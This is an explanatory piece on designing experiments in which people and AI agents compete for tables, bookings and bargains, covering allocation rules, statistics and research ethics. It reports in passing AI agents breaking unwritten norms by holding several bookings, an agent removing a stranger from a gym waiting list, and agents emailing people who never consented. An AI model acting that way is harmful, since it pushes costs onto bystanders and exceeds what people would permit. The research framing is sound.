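Vague writing then makes old results look current. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that about half of the abstracts it audited drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of about the models tested. Only 21% of full papers on reasoning models said whether reasoning was turned on. That setting alone changed the average trip time for GPT-5.4 Mini on the two roads by more than 15 minutes.

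*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) recommends separating what a study measured from what it implies about the present. Some findings last longer than others. A new model might not share an older model's tendency to take the first offer, for example, while the arithmetic of a lottery stays the same. Researchers can publish their software and instructions so that others can cheaply rerun the agents' part of a study. If the new agents behave differently, researchers also need to repeat the human part, because the participants were responding to the old agents.

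### A test of speed

Suppose researchers want to know whether agents win tables because first come, first served gives each table to the fastest requester, however small the lead. Each room has 10 people and 10 agents, and tables become free at random moments. The researchers set the agents' delay to either 0.5 seconds or 10 seconds, which is about how long a person needs. Separately, they allocate tables either first come, first served or by a lottery at the end of each minute.

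If every person takes 10 seconds, people should get roughly these shares of the tables:

| Allocation rule | Agents need 0.5 seconds | Agents need 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Almost none | 50% |
| One-minute lottery | 42% | 50% |

The 42% follows from the earlier calculation. Fast agents get into an earlier batch in about 16% of cases, and people win half of the rest.

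Researchers would measure the share of tables that people get and compare how much of it they lose to faster agents under each rule. The hypothesis predicts a loss of about 50 percentage points under first come, first served and 8 under the lottery. Roughly equal losses would count against it. If people did badly even against agents that need 10 seconds, response speed couldn't be the whole explanation. The agents might be gaining from constant attention, which researchers could test by giving people another task to do while they wait.

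A test of how speed affects agents should change only the delay before they act. In *Speed traps*, Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2023) mixed people with simple trading programs that acted about every second or every five seconds. Fast programs did better than people when buying in balanced markets. But when the only sellers were one or two programs, the fast ones cut their prices too quickly and earned very little. The fast programs also reacted to rejected offers while the slow ones ignored them, so speed wasn't the only difference.

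*Experiments in high-frequency trading* (Aldrich and López Vargas, 2019) provides a model for testing the allocation rule. It compared batch trading with continuous trading in a laboratory market and found that batch trading led to less predatory trading and less spending on speed. Temporary shocks also disturbed the market much less under batch trading.

### A test of norms

To find out why agents break unwritten rules, researchers can ask both people and agents to get a restaurant table for Friday evening. The restaurant cancels each booking with a 20% chance, and the participant or the agent's principal earns a bonus only if at least one booking survives. One booking gives an 80% chance of keeping a table and three give a 99% chance, so everyone has a reason to make extra bookings. The experiment has three versions, and the software accepts a second booking in all of them.

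| Version | What the participant sees |
|---|---|
| Written | A notice that each party may hold one table per evening |
| Unwritten | No notice |
| Contradicted | No notice, and a button that offers to hold another table for the same evening |

Before starting, the researchers should ask other people whether diners should hold several tables and how they think most people would answer. If opinion is divided, there is no norm for an agent to break.

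The outcome is the share of participants who hold more than one table. To test the hypothesis that agents treat what software permits as what people permit, researchers can compare how much the button raises that share among agents and among people. If the share rises from 30% to 70% among agents and from 10% to 20% among people, the result supports the hypothesis. If both groups respond equally, the result counts against it, because the agents would be interpreting the button much as people do.

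The written version helps identify the other failures. Agents that stop when they see the notice may not have known the norm. Agents that continue despite the notice know the norm, so they have probably put the task first.

### A test of exploitation

People may take advantage of agents because they think nobody gets hurt. To test this, researchers can have people bargain with agents and with each other over £10. In half of the rooms, the screen marks which counterparts are agents. In the other half, participants know only that some of them may be. The researchers separately vary whether an agent's earnings go to another participant or to nobody, and they explain this to everyone.

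Researchers should measure how much an agent earns from people and compare how much the label reduces those earnings under each arrangement. If the label costs an agent £1 when nobody benefits and 10p when a participant does, that supports the hypothesis. If it costs £1 either way, people are exploiting agents for some other reason. Researchers should also record how much people earn from agents and from each other, so that the same experiment can show whether the agents exploit anyone.

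Results depend on whether people know their partner is an AI and on what they are told about who receives its earnings. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) reports that expected payoffs were about 10% lower when people knew their partner was an AI, but no lower when they didn't know what it was. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* reports that more than 160 studies of people cooperating with machines have handled the machine's earnings in very different ways, and compares several of these approaches in an experiment with 1,198 people. In the dictator game, people shared almost twice as much with a machine when a person received its earnings as when the instructions didn't mention them, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*. People who were told nothing about the earnings apparently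 assumed whatever suited them.

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (November 2026) reports an experiment close to this design. Players with a human label earned about £0.07 more per agreement than players with an AI label, and the gap was similar whether the study described the AI as an agent or as a delegate. This similarity doesn't rule out that a human beneficiary matters, because the gap could have differed between the two descriptions by as much as £0.08, which is more than the gap itself. To count against that hypothesis, a study would need to be precise enough to detect the predicted effect.

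### Why each room counts once

In the speed test, everyone in a room has the same allocation rule and the same agents. An unusually quick person or a confusing first round affects everyone in that room, so their results resemble each other. As a result, 20 people in one room provide less information than 20 in separate rooms.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of people in each room and *ρ* is the within-group correlation, or how alike two people's results are because they shared a room. With 20 people per room and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8. An experiment with 480 people in 24 rooms then carries about as much information as one with 480/4.8, or 100, independent people. That is equivalent to about 25 independent people in each of the speed test's four conditions.

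Adding people to each room barely helps. With 40 people in each of the 24 rooms, the design effect rises to 8.8, so the 960 people provide only as much information as 109 independent people would. Splitting the same 960 people into 48 rooms of 20 provides as much information as 200 independent people.

An experiment can have fewer independent observations than its number of trials suggests. In an older study, *Evidencing the “Robot Phase Transition” in Human-agent Experimental Financial Markets*, Cartlidge and Cliff had six people and six trading robots share a market and varied the robots' delay from 0.1 to 10 seconds. With the fastest robots, 58.5% of trades were between two people or two robots, compared with 47.5% with the slowest. The analysis used 23 rounds of trading, but these came from only four groups of students, each of which played about six.

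Comparing people within a single market causes another problem, because one person's gain may be another's loss. Suppose 20 diners compete for 10 tables and researchers give half of them fast agents. The diners with agents get 8 tables and the others get 2. There are still only 10 tables, so the difference of 6 between the groups doesn't mean that agents gave diners as a whole 6 extra tables. To find out what agents do to a market as a whole, researchers have to compare markets that have them with markets that don't.

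The participants in the norms test work alone, so each person counts as a separate observation. But 500 runs of one model can show precisely how that model behaves without showing how agents behave in general, so a broader claim requires testing several models.

### What to report

An average for the whole room can hide who gained and who lost. A study of a mixed population should therefore report at least four things:

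- Outcomes for each type of participant. On the two roads, people in groups with 15 agents had much shorter trips than the group's average suggested.
- Losses to bystanders. A measure of Andrew's satisfaction with his agent would have missed the stranger it removed from the gym's waiting list.
- Results at several agent shares, such as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. A study that stops at 50% can miss a threshold just above it.
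- Time to recover. Researchers can double the number of requests for two minutes and measure how long people's waiting times take to return to normal. If some rooms never recover, the report should say so and not leave them out of the average.

### Running mixed groups

Software for these experiments already exists. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai et al., 2025) describes a free platform, developed mainly at Google DeepMind, on which people and agents can chat, vote and bargain in real time. Over 12 months, 88 experimenters created 597 experiments on it, and it recorded 9,195 participant entries. When faster models came out, agents answered so quickly that they dominated conversations. The developers responded by adding an adjustable typing delay, which is almost the control that the speed test needs.

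Keeping a group together is harder. Experimenters removed participants 393 times, in about 4% of entries. If each person in a room of 20 has a 4% chance of dropping out, about 44% of rooms will keep all 20. Replacing a missing person with an agent would keep the room full but increase the proportion of agents.

Payments to participants are a small part of the cost. People in the chip-trading study earned about $12 each, so paying 480 people at that rate would cost less than $6,000, before recruitment fees. In June, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offered grants of up to $300,000 or $1 million for research on the safety of many interacting agents. It covers realistic test environments, the behaviour of agent networks, identity and reputation systems, and ways to monitor agents after release. The call is mainly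 about agents dealing with each other, so applicants who want to include people would have to explain why.

### People who did not volunteer

The people who traded chips had given informed consent, but a field test often reaches people who haven't. The AI Village's agents sent their thank-you emails to programmers who had never agreed to take part. Even a harmless message takes up the recipient's time, and 1,000 three-minute test calls to restaurants would take up 50 hours of staff time.

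Researchers could ask restaurants in advance to accept a few unannounced calls over three months and pay them for each one. The staff would know about the study but not which calls belonged to it. Owners who hate machines would probably refuse to join, so the results would overstate people's tolerance. In the European Union, the disclosure duty would probably rule out a version in which the caller hides that it is an AI.

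Bystanders are harder to protect, since nobody knows in advance who they will be. In the office that can clear 100 cases a week and normally receives 90, adding eight test requests a week raises the average wait from half a working day to two and a half days. The office may have agreed to this, but the 90 people with real claims haven't, and a late payment could cause them to miss their rent.

Researchers can avoid much of this harm by testing on a copy of the system or paying for extra capacity. For example, a restaurant could set aside tables it wouldn't otherwise have offered and let only volunteers and their agents compete for them. If a test must run on a live service, researchers should limit the number of requests, make sure they can undo every action, and decide in advance what would make them stop. A benefits office could end the trial as soon as the average wait exceeds one day,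 even if it can't yet prove that the agents caused the delay.
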